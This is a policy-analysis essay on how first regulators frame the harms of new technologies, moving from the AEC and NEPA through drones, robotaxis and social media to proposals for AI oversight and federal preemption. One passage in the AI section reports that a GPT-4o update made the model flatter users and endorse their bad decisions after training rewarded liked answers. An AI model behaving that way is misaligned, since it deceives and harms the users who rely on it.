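Meanwhile, the states were acting on the harm themselves. A federal law of 1965 had encouraged them to set water-quality standards, and by late 1967 Vermont's standards limited how much a plant could warm the river. Few utilities planned cooling towers in 1967, but by early 1970 more than half of the 85 nuclear plants on order or under construction had some kind of cooling system. At the prices Walker gives, the tallest type of tower would have cost between $2 million and $5 million for a plant of Vermont Yankee's size. That was not prohibitive, so regulating the harm was feasible.

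State action had limits, though. New Hampshire and Massachusetts had stricter standards than Vermont, but the plant was not in their territory. A U.S. Senate committee also found that some state agencies doubted they had the power to control nuclear plants.

### A duty on every federal agency

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. The act requires every federal agency to consider the environment in its decisions, whatever the agency's own statute covers. Before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, an agency must write a detailed statement of the likely damage and the alternatives. Senator Henry Jackson, the main sponsor, said that agencies would no longer be able to claim they had no mandate to consider such consequences.

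NEPA also requires agencies to find ways to give weight to environmental values that nobody has yet quantified. Congress was therefore trying to address unmeasured harms long before Kaminski wrote about them.

The AEC took eleven months to adopt rules under NEPA, and the rules let it avoid much of the work the law required. In April 1971 a federal trial court held that it could not review the AEC's refusal to hear evidence about heat from a planned New York plant, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Lloyd Harbor Study Group, Inc. v. Seaborg* (1971).

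### Calvert Cliffs'

Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged four of the new rules. In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit rejected all four rules in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*.

| The AEC's rule | The court's objection |
|---|---|
| Licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if somebody raised them | The duty is the agency's own, and opponents may lack the money or information to raise them |
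| Nobody could raise issues other than radiation at hearings announced before 4 March 1971 | NEPA had been in force since 1 January 1970 |
| If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, such as those for water quality, the AEC would not examine the matter | A plant can meet a standard and still do more damage than its benefits justify |
| The AEC would not consider changes to plants already under construction until they applied to operate | By then changes might cost so much that everyone would put up with the damage |

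Judge Skelly Wright's opinion distinguished NEPA's goals from its procedures. The goals are flexible, so a court probably could not overturn a licence merely because it would have balanced the costs and benefits differently. But agencies must follow the procedures "to the fullest extent possible", which the court took to mean in every case unless another statute clearly conflicted. An agency that did not properly weigh the environmental costs broke the law, even if its final decision was reasonable. The AEC argued that the country urgently needed electricity, but the court did not accept this as a reason to skip the weighing.

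The weakest part of the opinion concerns water. Jackson had told the Senate that a licensing agency would not need a detailed statement on water quality if a state had certified the plant. The judges thought the Act's text was clear enough to outweigh that remark. In 1972 Congress moved closer to Jackson's position by barring licensing agencies from using NEPA to set their own limits on water pollution, including heat. Water regulators set those limits, but the AEC still had to weigh the damage when deciding whether a plant was worthwhile.

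The AEC did not appeal, and it rewrote its rules within two months. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) explained that the AEC now had to assess a broad range of conventional environmental effects for every plant seeking a construction permit or operating licence. Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* puts the resulting halt in licensing at eighteen months. The halt was partial, because the AEC let some finished plants start operating in 1972, but the delay was expensive for companies with reactors awaiting licences.

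The new duty changed what the AEC examined, but its effect on the agency's decisions is less clear. Vermont Yankee's licensing board had refused to consider the plant's warm water, but the agency now wrote its own *Final Environmental Statement* describing how the plant would take in and return its cooling water. Calvert Cliffs still received its first operating licence in 1974.

### Separating promotion from regulation

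In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a new energy research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion.

The split removed a reason for the regulator to be lenient with the industry, but unlike NEPA, it did not add to the harms the regulator had to consider. The NRC inherited responsibility for radiation under the 1954 Act and the duty to consider the environment under NEPA. An agency with no interest in promoting nuclear power might have been quicker to ask Congress for authority over heat, but it would still have needed Congress to agree.

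### What the states could still not do

In 1976, California tested the limits of the old framing by banning new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste permanently. Reactors were storing their used fuel in pools of water, and some risked running out of room. Two utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the ban.

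All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), let the ban stand. Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, writes that this surprised many observers, because the Court had usually deferred to the NRC. But the majority upheld the ban only because California had given an economic reason for it, which was that without a disposal method, waste might become very expensive to manage or force reactors to close. States had always decided whether a power plant was needed and worth its cost. If California had banned the plants because it thought them unsafe, the majority said, federal law would have preempted the ban.

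The majority took this line from the 1954 Act and a 1959 amendment, which left states free to regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The same phrase had helped the AEC refuse New Hampshire's evidence about warm water in 1969, and in 1983 it helped California stop reactors. NEPA had widened what the federal regulator had to consider, but the original concern with radiation still defined its exclusive authority.

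States had the most freedom over harms that the first regulator had left out, and the least over radiation, the danger people feared most. Minnesota had already lost a case over its attempt to regulate radioactive discharges from nuclear plants. A state that thought the NRC was too lax therefore had a strong incentive to present its concern as economic. The Court declined to look for California's real motive, partly because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and partly because a state could stop plants one at a time on economic grounds anyway.

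Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, disagreed with the majority and argued in a separate opinion that a state could ban plants out of concern for safety. Congress had also made exceptions, such as a 1977 law that let states regulate radioactive air pollution. The Court added another in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), when it held that federal law did not preempt punitive damages under state law for a worker's contamination with plutonium. A jury applying state law could therefore punish a company for a radiation hazard that state regulators could not control. *State regulation of nuclear power and national energy policy* pairs *Silkwood* with the California case as redefining the limits of preemption.

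### What made the AEC change?

The AEC kept to its framing until Congress and a court forced it to change, as the modest version of the claim predicts. It did not have to weigh thermal pollution properly until more than five years after the Fish and Wildlife Service's letter. The strong version fits this case less well, because at least one state had a binding limit on heat within two years of that letter.

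Widening the AEC's duties probably required a new statute. The courts ruled for the AEC in 1969 and against it in 1971, on much the same kind of harm, and Congress had passed NEPA in between. The comparison is imperfect because different judges decided the two cases and public concern about the environment had grown. Sports Illustrated's *The Nukes Are in Hot Water* (1969) took the dispute to a national audience a week after New Hampshire lost. But in 1971 the D.C. Circuit cited the 1969 ruling as an account of the law before NEPA and did not suggest it was wrong.

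It also helped that NEPA applied to all agencies. A bill about nuclear plants would have had to get past the Joint Committee, whereas a general environmental bill could go through other committees, including the one on which Dingell had questioned Price. Baumgartner and Jones describe this kind of change of venue.

NEPA alone did not change the AEC's behaviour, as the agency's first rules under the statute showed. Opponents needed a duty specific enough for a court to enforce, and the requirement to write a detailed statement gave them one. They also had a strong practical advantage because a nuclear plant could not operate without a licence. After the court ruled, the AEC could not issue more licences without legal risk until it complied, so ignoring the judgment would have hurt the industry it wanted to help.

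One case can't show that all these conditions are necessary, or that they would be sufficient elsewhere. NEPA came out of an unusual wave of public concern, and cooling towers were a known, affordable remedy. The Act also covers only the environment. It required the FAA to consider drones' effect on scenery, even though the agency refused to write privacy rules for them. NEPA requires an agency to consider a harm before acting, but lets it approve the project anyway.

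## What the cases share and where they differ

The Atomic Energy Commission eventually had to weigh a harm that it had formally refused to consider. None of the other first regulators has. Someone else, usually a state, brought most of the harms they left out under the law, and a few are still hardly covered.

In the table, each wait starts when people raised the harm or when the regulator asserted authority, whichever was later. AI has two entries because its first regulator depends on how broadly one defines the technology.

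| First regulator and date | Harms inside its framing | Harm left out, and when people raised it | Who took it up | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones: FAA, 2007 | Collisions, loss of control | Surveillance by private operators, 2012 | Texas, 2013; Congress, 2018, for broken promises only | 1 year; 6 years |
| Self-driving cars: NHTSA, 2016 | Crashes, vehicle defects | Blocked fire engines, 2022 | California, 2024 | 2 years |
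| | | Recording of passers-by, 2017 | No federal body | At least 9 years |
| | | Drivers' jobs, 2023 | Nobody | At least 3 years |
| Social media: FTC, 1998 | Broken promises, young children's data | Teenagers' compulsive use, 2021 | California, 2024 | 3 years |
| AI in general: FTC, 2021 | Deception | Catastrophe, before 2021 | Commerce Department, 2023 | Under 3 years |
| Frontier models: Commerce Department, 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Self-harm linked to chatbots, 2024 | California, 2025 | 1 year |
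| | | Sexual deepfakes, 2017 | Virginia, 2019 | None |
| | | Discrimination, before 2023 | Congress, in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | None |
| | | Job loss, 2023 | Connecticut, 2026, for disclosure only | 3 years |
| Nuclear power: AEC, 1954 | Radiation | Heated river water, 1966 | Vermont, by late 1967; the AEC itself, 1971 | Under 2 years; 5 years |

Strictly speaking, regulators refused to address only two of these harms, drone surveillance and heated water, because only those cases involved a request that the regulator officially turned down. The FTC, by contrast, never ruled that compulsive use of social media was outside its authority.

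### How the choice of dates matters

For drones, the wait begins in 2012 whichever starting date is used, because EPIC petitioned in March of that year. The starting date could be 2007, when the FAA barred unauthorised business flights, or 2012, when Congress first told the agency to integrate drones into the airspace, according to FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*.

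The refusal is harder to date, because EPIC has described a letter of November 2014, the proposed rule of February 2015 and the final rule of June 2016 as denials of its petition. The ambiguity matters little now, because all three are more than ten years old.

The date of first regulation is most doubtful for self-driving cars. In 2016 NHTSA told Google how the agency's binding standards applied to a car without human controls, but Nevada had licensed a self-driving test car in 2012. If the states were the first regulators, the cars that blocked fire engines are hardly an example of the first regulator neglecting a harm, because California was dealing with a problem in a field it already regulated.

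For social media, the wait for California's law would be two years if counted from the advocacy groups' petition of November 2022. Keeping the original start date but ending with the first jury verdict on addictive design, in March 2026, would make it nearly five years. Counting from the GeoCities case in 1998 to California's law would give 26 years, but would include years when the FTC could not have acted on these apps because they did not exist.

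Which harms AI's first regulator left out depends on which agency counts as the first. The FTC left out catastrophe, while the Commerce Department left out suicides, bias and lost jobs. People worried about either set of harms can therefore cite the same history as proof that the first regulator ignored their concerns.

### Persistence and neglect

The cases support the modest version of the claim, that a first regulator keeps to its original framing. The FAA still has no privacy rule for drone operators. The AEC resisted for five years, until Congress and a court forced it to change. The FTC concentrated on broken promises for more than 20 years before using its power over unfair practices more boldly, and it has never brought a case against a company over a feed that is compulsive but truthfully described.

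NHTSA extended its authority from brakes to driving software without a new statute, but it still looks mainly for crashes. An agency can evidently take on a lot of new work without changing which harms it looks for.

The FAA has been slightly inconsistent on privacy. It was unwilling to write a general privacy rule, but GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) reports that the agency put privacy terms into its agreements with the lead participants in its drone test sites and pilot programme.

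The Commerce Department lost its role too soon for this case to test the modest version of the claim, but its list of harms remained in use afterward. A framing can apparently last without the regulator that adopted it if enough other people use it.

*Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) gives some reason to doubt that persistence is typical. It describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied the Clean Air Act to climate change, although Congress had not changed the agency's authority under the Act for over twenty years. In Freeman and Spence's account, agencies facing a new problem sometimes expand or deliberately shrink their jurisdiction, depending on what politicians want and what courts are likely to allow.

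The climate example is a weaker objection than it first appears, because it is closer to the AEC's history than to a voluntary change of mind. The EPA refused in 2003 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and changed course only after the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covered them.

For every harm in the table that anyone took up, the first response came within about three years. The strong version of the claim, that harms the first regulator leaves out go unaddressed, is therefore false if it means that nobody does anything about them.

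But this is an easy test to pass in a country with 50 states. Suppose each state independently has a 2 per cent chance each year of passing a law on some harm. The chance that at least one state acts is about 64 per cent in the first year (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about 95 per cent within three years. Yet someone living in a particular state would wait 50 years on average for that state to act.

Drone privacy laws spread faster than that. GAO found that at least 26 states had addressed drone privacy by 2019, seven years after EPIC's petition, though its count included resolutions and executive orders. That left up to 24 states without a drone-specific privacy measure. So for most of the harms left out, whether people have a remedy depends on where they live. The strong version is nearly right only about job loss and, at the federal level, about companies that film the public without breaking a promise.

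### What holds a framing in place

The drone case is the best evidence for the effect of statutory limits, because European legislators put privacy into an aviation law. *Essential requirements for unmanned aircraft* (2018), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), sets out its requirements. Operators must know the privacy rules that apply to their flights. Where the risk warrants it, a drone must protect personal data by design and make the purpose of its operation easy to identify, which is similar to what EPIC wanted from the FAA. Operators must register if their drone could hit a person with more than 80 joules of energy, or if its operation poses a risk to privacy.

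An aviation law can therefore deal with privacy if legislators want it to, though this does not prove that European aviation officials protect privacy well. *Chapter III Substantive Requirements* (2018), from the same regulation, leaves member states free to make their own drone rules on privacy, as a matter outside the regulation's scope. The EU, unlike the United States, also had a general data protection law to build on.

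Accumulated doctrine had more effect at the FTC, whose statute was broad. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* adds that even a new remedy can rest on an old theory of harm. The FTC required Everalbum to delete its models, a severe penalty, but only because the company had misled its users, so a more candid company could have built the same models.

EPIC did not get an answer about the FAA's duties because the court found that it lacked standing. Sentelle applied a test from a 2007 lawsuit against NHTSA, under which someone who fears a future injury must show both a substantially increased risk and a substantial probability of harm. The opinion also distinguished EPIC from PETA, an animal-rights group that could sue the Department of Agriculture for failing to regulate the treatment of birds because it had shown that the department's inaction deprived it of inspection reports and a way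 to file complaints. EPIC had not shown a comparable loss.

The comparison suggests that groups can generally sue more easily over an agency's inaction when a statute already provides for inspections or complaints about the harm. If the statute provides for neither, a group has less to lose from the agency's inaction and therefore weaker grounds to sue.

The data a regulator collects can reinforce its framing of harm. NHTSA's crash reports, for example, leave out robotaxis that block a fire engine without crashing. San Francisco's fire department filled this gap by recording such incidents itself. When no official witnesses the harm, as when software rejects an applicant, the people affected can't easily compile a similar record.

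Preemption has so far done less than one might expect to stop states and cities from addressing harms that the first federal regulator left out. In the nuclear case, it mostly protected the AEC's control over radiation, the harm the agency recognised. The FAA likewise left privacy largely to the states. Newton lost in court because its drone ordinance also interfered with flight. Pending bills such as the SELF DRIVE Act pose a greater danger because they could preempt state law before a federal agency is ready to take over.

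### Which harms regulators later admitted

Federal regulators later took up heated river water, radon from old uranium waste, identifying drone operators, surveillance by foreign drone makers, and sexual deepfakes. They have not taken up general filming by American drones and robotaxis, compulsive use of social media feeds that companies describe truthfully, or job loss.

Harms close to a regulator's existing mandate were more likely to be addressed, but often only in part. With Remote ID, for example, EPIC got the identifying signal it wanted but no requirement to disclose filming. Being close to the mandate also did not guarantee action. Compulsive use plausibly fits the FTC's test for unfairness, but the agency has not made it the basis of a case against a social network.

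National security arguments led to restrictions on foreign-made drones and on Chinese technology in connected cars, but not on recording by American companies, so they are a poor substitute for a privacy law.

Of the harms on this list, federal regulators took up heated water, radon and deepfakes most fully, and they did so under new statutes. But Congress can also write a narrow statute, as it did with section 375 on drone companies' privacy policies.

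Courts seldom made a regulator consider a wider range of harms without a new statute. New Hampshire and EPIC both lost, while the opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant won because they could rely on NEPA, which was new. The 2007 climate case is an important exception, but its plaintiffs included states, and the Supreme Court gave states special consideration on standing. Lawsuits against companies, such as the one Meta settled with the states, have been more successful because the plaintiffs did not have to persuade a regulator to act.

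An agency may not take a harm seriously even when the harm falls within its remit. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) argues that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. Its main example is the US Forest Service, which has to provide timber as well as protect wildlife and water. Some observers accuse the Service of putting timber first.

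*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a statistical study of a broad set of US federal agencies, similarly found that those balancing more programmes performed worse. It attributes much of the problem to agencies having to take conflicting stances towards the people or firms their programmes target. The study counted programmes, not harms, and Congress may give more programmes to agencies whose work was already difficult. Still, if Congress had told the FAA to protect privacy in 2012, the agency might have created a small privacy office that lost most of its arguments with the engineers. A broad mandate may therefore differ less from a narrow one in practice than it does in law.

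### The rival explanations

Congress did much to keep several framings narrow. FAA officials told GAO that Congress had not required privacy regulation in the agency's 2016 or 2018 reauthorisation acts, so its omission from the 2012 Act was not a single oversight. Yet Congress often amends old statutes. *The Amended Statute* (Cross, 2025) reports more than 8,000 amendments to federal statutes each year, although a corrected cross-reference counts the same as a new power in that total.

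Congress can leave an old framing in place without approving of it. AEI's *Congress Takes Up an Old Problem* describes a March 2026 hearing on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, at which lawmakers and witnesses largely agreed that the framework was outdated but struggled to decide what should replace it.

The coalition that passed a law may also affect how long it lasts. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. A Republican Congress passed the Telecommunications Act and a Democratic president signed it, so their theory would lead us to expect it to be less durable. Yet the main protection in section 230 has lasted 30 years. One law can't refute a statistical tendency. Maltzman and Shipan also studied whether Congress amended a law at all, and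 Congress can amend a law many times without changing which harms it covers.

The nature of the harm explains little about drone surveillance, since Texas and the EU both wrote rules on it. Regulators with quite different mandates have all left job loss alone, and the history of Uber suggests that this is less because of the nature of the harm than because workers' complaints get little political attention. *The regulation of labor platforms* found that labour was the least regulated part of Uber's business in the United States and had hardly come up in elected bodies. The officials who dealt with Uber were mostly in cities and states, not at the FTC or NHTSA, yet they too paid little attention to workers' complaints.

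In *Regulating Uber*, Thelen (2018) compared the company's reception in the United States, Germany and Sweden. In the United States, cities and states mostly accommodated Uber, while disputes over drivers' employment status went to the courts and stalled. German taxi firms quickly turned the conflict into a national one about obeying the law, and almost shut the company down before employment became a major issue. In Sweden, taxi operators, unions and tax authorities united over unpaid tax, partly because Swedes' core social benefits depend less on being an employee.

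Uber thus became a different problem in each country, which supports the idea that existing institutions shape how harm is defined. But the institutions that mattered included courts, welfare systems and trade associations as well as regulators. Thelen also found that how strictly a country had regulated taxis beforehand did not predict what happened to Uber. Both findings suggest that the first regulator matters less than the claim implies.

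Lobbying also affects the outcome, but the strongest industry does not always win. *The politics of platform capitalism*, a study of Uber in New York, found that the success of regulation depended on whether its supporters could mobilise a broad coalition. The nuclear industry had money and the support of its regulator and a congressional committee, but it still had to accept environmental reviews. Lobbying explains the handling of job loss better than that of any other harm, because most large employers would unite against limits on automation.

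These causes can also act together. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* proposes that when a financial regulator has several vague goals, path dependence, political control and economic turbulence influence which ones it chooses. On the evidence here, the mandate best explains what a first regulator refuses to do. Whether anyone else then helps depends more on politics and existing laws.

### The limits of the comparison

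Five technologies are a small sample, and they are not independent. The table lists California three times as the body that took up a harm the first regulator had left out. The FTC was the first regulator of two of the technologies and has dealt with complaints about all the others except nuclear power. If California had been less active, several harms would have gone unaddressed for longer, even with the same first regulators.

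The way the cases came to notice is a more serious problem. Suppose nine in ten agencies quietly widen their view when a new harm appears. Nobody petitions or sues those nine, and few scholars write about them. The tenth produces a long record of refusals, so a comparison based on famous disputes would find persistence nearly every time. Freeman and Spence wanted to explain how agencies adapt, so their examples have the opposite bias.

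Researchers can also favor the cases they know. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews work on domestic AI regulation and other subjects, observes that authors tend to recommend adapting the oversight models in their own case studies. A writer who starts with the AEC will probably draw lessons for AI from nuclear regulation, even if nuclear power is a poor comparison.

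It would be more informative to follow one technology through several regulators at once, which AI makes possible. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) notes that aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other hazardous industries had their own regulatory structures before AI arrived, and that these tend to influence how each industry governs AI. Researchers could list the complaints about similar AI tools in each industry now, before anyone knows which will become scandals, and then record which harms each regulator takes up. For instance, if hospitals and airlines used much the same scheduling software and only one regulator looked into its effects on staff, the difference could not be due to the software.

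## What the cases imply for AI oversight bodies

The FAA, the AEC and the FTC mostly kept to the harms they started with, and states or courts dealt with many of the others. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to cover more harms can give it a broader mandate from the start. The legislature can also accept a narrow mandate and make sure other bodies remain free to act, which seems at least as important.

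### A single agency for AI

In a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a federal robotics commission. Agencies were then dealing with robots case by case, often without the necessary expertise. When drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, for example, NHTSA borrowed engineers from NASA to examine the electronics. Calo's commission would have employed such engineers permanently to advise other agencies, Congress and the courts, without taking over their powers.

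Later proposals were more ambitious. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. The same month Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create a commission that would write rules for digital platforms, including rules on the fairness and safety of their algorithms.

An agency with such a broad mandate could not dismiss a complaint the way the FAA dismissed EPIC's. It might also notice when one fault causes several kinds of harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter users and endorse their bad decisions. The company partly blamed training that rewarded answers people liked. Officials concerned only with catastrophe might have dismissed this as a consumer problem, but it was also evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody intended.

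The main reason to doubt that a broad mandate would help is Biber's argument that politicians reward results they can see, so officials at agencies with several goals tend to neglect the rest. For example, the Minerals Management Service, which leased American waters to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year for the government and was also responsible for drilling safety. Its revenue was easier to see than the blowouts it prevented. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in 2010, the Interior Department split up the agency, and a presidential commission concluded that the agency had pursued revenue at the expense of safety.

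A broad AI agency might neglect catastrophe for the same reason. Complaints about chatbots and deepfakes would arrive every day, while the staff who tested whether models could help with pathogens would have no visible results when they prevented a disaster. The agency might also neglect harms to dignity, which are hard to count. It would probably do most about injuries that are frequent and easy to document. Biber considered dividing such agencies and giving outside agencies a formal say in their decisions, but found drawbacks to both.

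### A specialist body beside other regulators

A body responsible only for catastrophic risk would not have to divide its staff in this way. Regulators of medicine, transport and employment would continue to deal with AI in their own fields.

Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the federal government should start building this expertise now because it can't do so in days or even months. In June 2026, export controls on Anthropic's Fable model in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use, and the company had no established procedure for contesting the decision.

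Bullock also doubts that states can do the technical work. Developers choose and pay their auditors under the Illinois law, which gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed standards. Auditors may therefore compete to give their clients the least trouble. A federal regulator could license auditors and revoke the licences of careless ones. This argument about audits is convincing, though it depends on an administration that wants them to work. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

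A specialist body will leave gaps wherever no other regulator is responsible. A chatbot may give medical advice, rewrite a CV and console a lonely user in the same conversation, and no sector regulator oversees all of it. Congress can fill such gaps one at a time. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill, passed by the Senate in January 2026, that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them. But somebody must first notice the gap, and a specialist body mostly collects information about the harms it already regulates, so it may learn of others only after they have become scandals.

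### A duty for every agency

Congress could instead require every agency to consider the harms of AI, as NEPA requires them to consider environmental harms. Before the FAA approved software for a delivery network, for instance, it might have to publish an assessment of what the drones would record. Agencies would use the powers and expertise they already have, and none could say that AI was outside its mandate.

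In March 2023 the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, including safety, fairness and a way for people to contest decisions. It expected to later require regulators by law to consider the principles, but had not done so when it lost power in July 2024. In the United States, the White House budget office told agencies in 2024 to assess the risks of AI that they used themselves. The instruction did not cover the AI of companies they regulated.

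A duty of this kind works best when an agency has a decision to make. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant could enforce NEPA because the plant needed a licence. A company does not generally need federal permission to release a chatbot, so there would be no decision to delay until an agency had written its assessment. The duty would improve how agencies handle drone permits and robotaxi exemptions, but would do little about chatbots unless Congress introduced licensing. Agencies with no AI specialists might also produce worthless paperwork.

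### Keeping the list of harms open

Legislators can also schedule reviews of their first list of harms, since it will be incomplete. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. A new prohibition needs legislation, but the Commission can itself add high-risk uses within the areas the Act already covers. That power goes further than the review clauses in the American state laws, which lead only to recommendations.

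At regular reviews, people can complain about neglected harms and the industry can ask for looser rules. The 2026 amendment to the Act gave something to both groups by banning nudification apps and delaying the rules for hiring software.

Reviews depend on good information, and aviation offers a model for collecting it. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same accident. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report anything they think is unsafe, even if it caused no accident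 and broke no rule.

A similar system for AI would accept reports from users, doctors and employees about any harm, and its staff would pass each one to an agency with the power to act on it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is a partial step toward this because its definition of an adverse incident includes serious damage to civil liberties and labour markets as well as loss of control.

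The main drawback of open reporting is noisy data. People would submit trivial and false reports, and the totals would rise with publicity. Totals would also be hard to compare across products. A chatbot with 500 million users and 500 reports has one report per million users, while one with a million users and 50 reports has 50 times that rate. The reports would help discover unfamiliar problems but not measure how common they are. Open reporting still seems the least burdensome protection against a narrow mandate, because it lets a specialist body learn about other harms without becoming responsible for all of them.

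### When preemption creates a gap

A narrow federal law does much more damage if it also stops the states from addressing harms that it does not cover. Neither the new law nor the states can then deal with those harms.

If *P* lies entirely within *F*, there are no such harms. The federal protection may still be weaker than the state law it replaces, but somebody remains responsible. If *P* includes every harm from AI and *F* includes only catastrophe, states can no longer pass their own AI laws on suicide, discrimination or deepfakes, and the federal law does not address those harms.

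A federal agency generally can't, on its own, give up its authority over a harm and also stop states from addressing it. When the FCC gave up most of its authority over broadband in 2017, it also tried to stop states from passing their own net neutrality rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could not preempt state law in an area where it lacked the authority to regulate. Congress, however, can forbid states to address a harm without directing any federal agency to do so.

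Suppose Congress passes a law dealing only with catastrophic risk. A depressed man of 40 in California then spends months talking to a companion chatbot. It discourages him from seeing his friends, and when he mentions suicide, it does not refer him to a crisis service. He kills himself. The federal law does not cover his death, which also falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

If a federal law preempts only state rules on catastrophic risk, it displaces California's SB 53 but leaves the state's companion chatbot law in force. That law requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users. The family of a suicidal user can sue a company for violating it as well as for negligence, and the state's attorney general can investigate the company's safety claims. If the protocol is inadequate, the legislature can strengthen the requirement, and other states can copy the change.

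If the federal law preempts all state AI law, California can't require a protocol. The family's options afterwards would depend on the federal law's exceptions. Congress might preserve laws that apply to everyone, such as negligence law. The family could then still sue, but without the chatbot law they would have to persuade a court that a careful company would have had a protocol. If Congress also preempted negligence claims, as the Supreme Court found it had for some medical devices in *Riegel*, the family might have no claim.

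The federal law is equally narrow whether its preemption is limited or total. Limited preemption leaves suicide prevention to the states, while total preemption stops states from writing rules to prevent suicide and provides no federal rules in their place.

### The federal proposals of 2025 and 2026

Congress came close to total preemption in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill exempted generally applicable laws but, as Bullock notes, would have put essentially nothing in place of the laws it blocked. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which would have made SB 53 and California's first chatbot law largely unenforceable. Newsom signed both laws within the next four months.

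President Trump then asked Congress to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill. Republicans dropped the idea in December after state legislators of both parties, parents and unions opposed it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. That month, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since then. EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law. An agency can preempt one only within the authority Congress has given it, and the FCC has little authority over AI.

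In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They revised its provisions on frontier models and introduced them in July as *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
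| Harms that developers must manage | Catastrophic risks, much as in SB 53 but without the single-incident condition | Catastrophic risks, with the single-incident condition restored |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | New obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| State laws preserved | General laws, common-law claims and rules on activities after release | General laws, most rules on use, protection of minors and state purchasing |
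| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None |
| Main federal body | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

The June draft defined the federal duties by the type of harm but the preemption by the stage of the work, so it preempted state laws well beyond the harms that the federal duties covered. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also preempt part of another California law, on marking AI-generated images, sound and video. Neither law is about catastrophe. Trahan's office argued that preemption would spare start-ups and open-source developers, and that voluntary federal standards could replace compulsory marking.

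Under the June draft, California could still have required the dead man's chatbot to refer him to a crisis service, because the draft preserved rules on what happens after a model's release. But a state probably could not have required developers to test, before release, how a model responds to suicidal users. Bullock points out that "specifically regulating" appears in no earlier preemption law, so it was unclear how broadly courts would interpret it.

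In return for preempting state rules, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million, and let state attorneys general see confidential reports and enforce the federal rules. It also had sections on disclosing AI's role in mass layoffs and on studying help for displaced workers. Even so, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil-society and labour groups all opposed it. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet, but that its preemption made it worse than nothing as written. He would have accepted what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replace only the equivalent state rules.

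The FRONTIER Act comes close to that. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill's preemption clause is aimed at closely related laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has. A provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding that the danger remained.

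One part of the preemption clause is still too wide. It covers a developer's reports to a state about any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones. A company that builds and runs its own chatbot could argue that California may no longer require its annual reports on suicidal users, at least where the users are adults. California would have a good counterargument, since the clause's heading refers to frontier AI and the bill preserves most rules on how companies deploy chatbots. But if the company won, neither California nor the federal government would require the reports. Adding "catastrophic" to the clause would remove the doubt.

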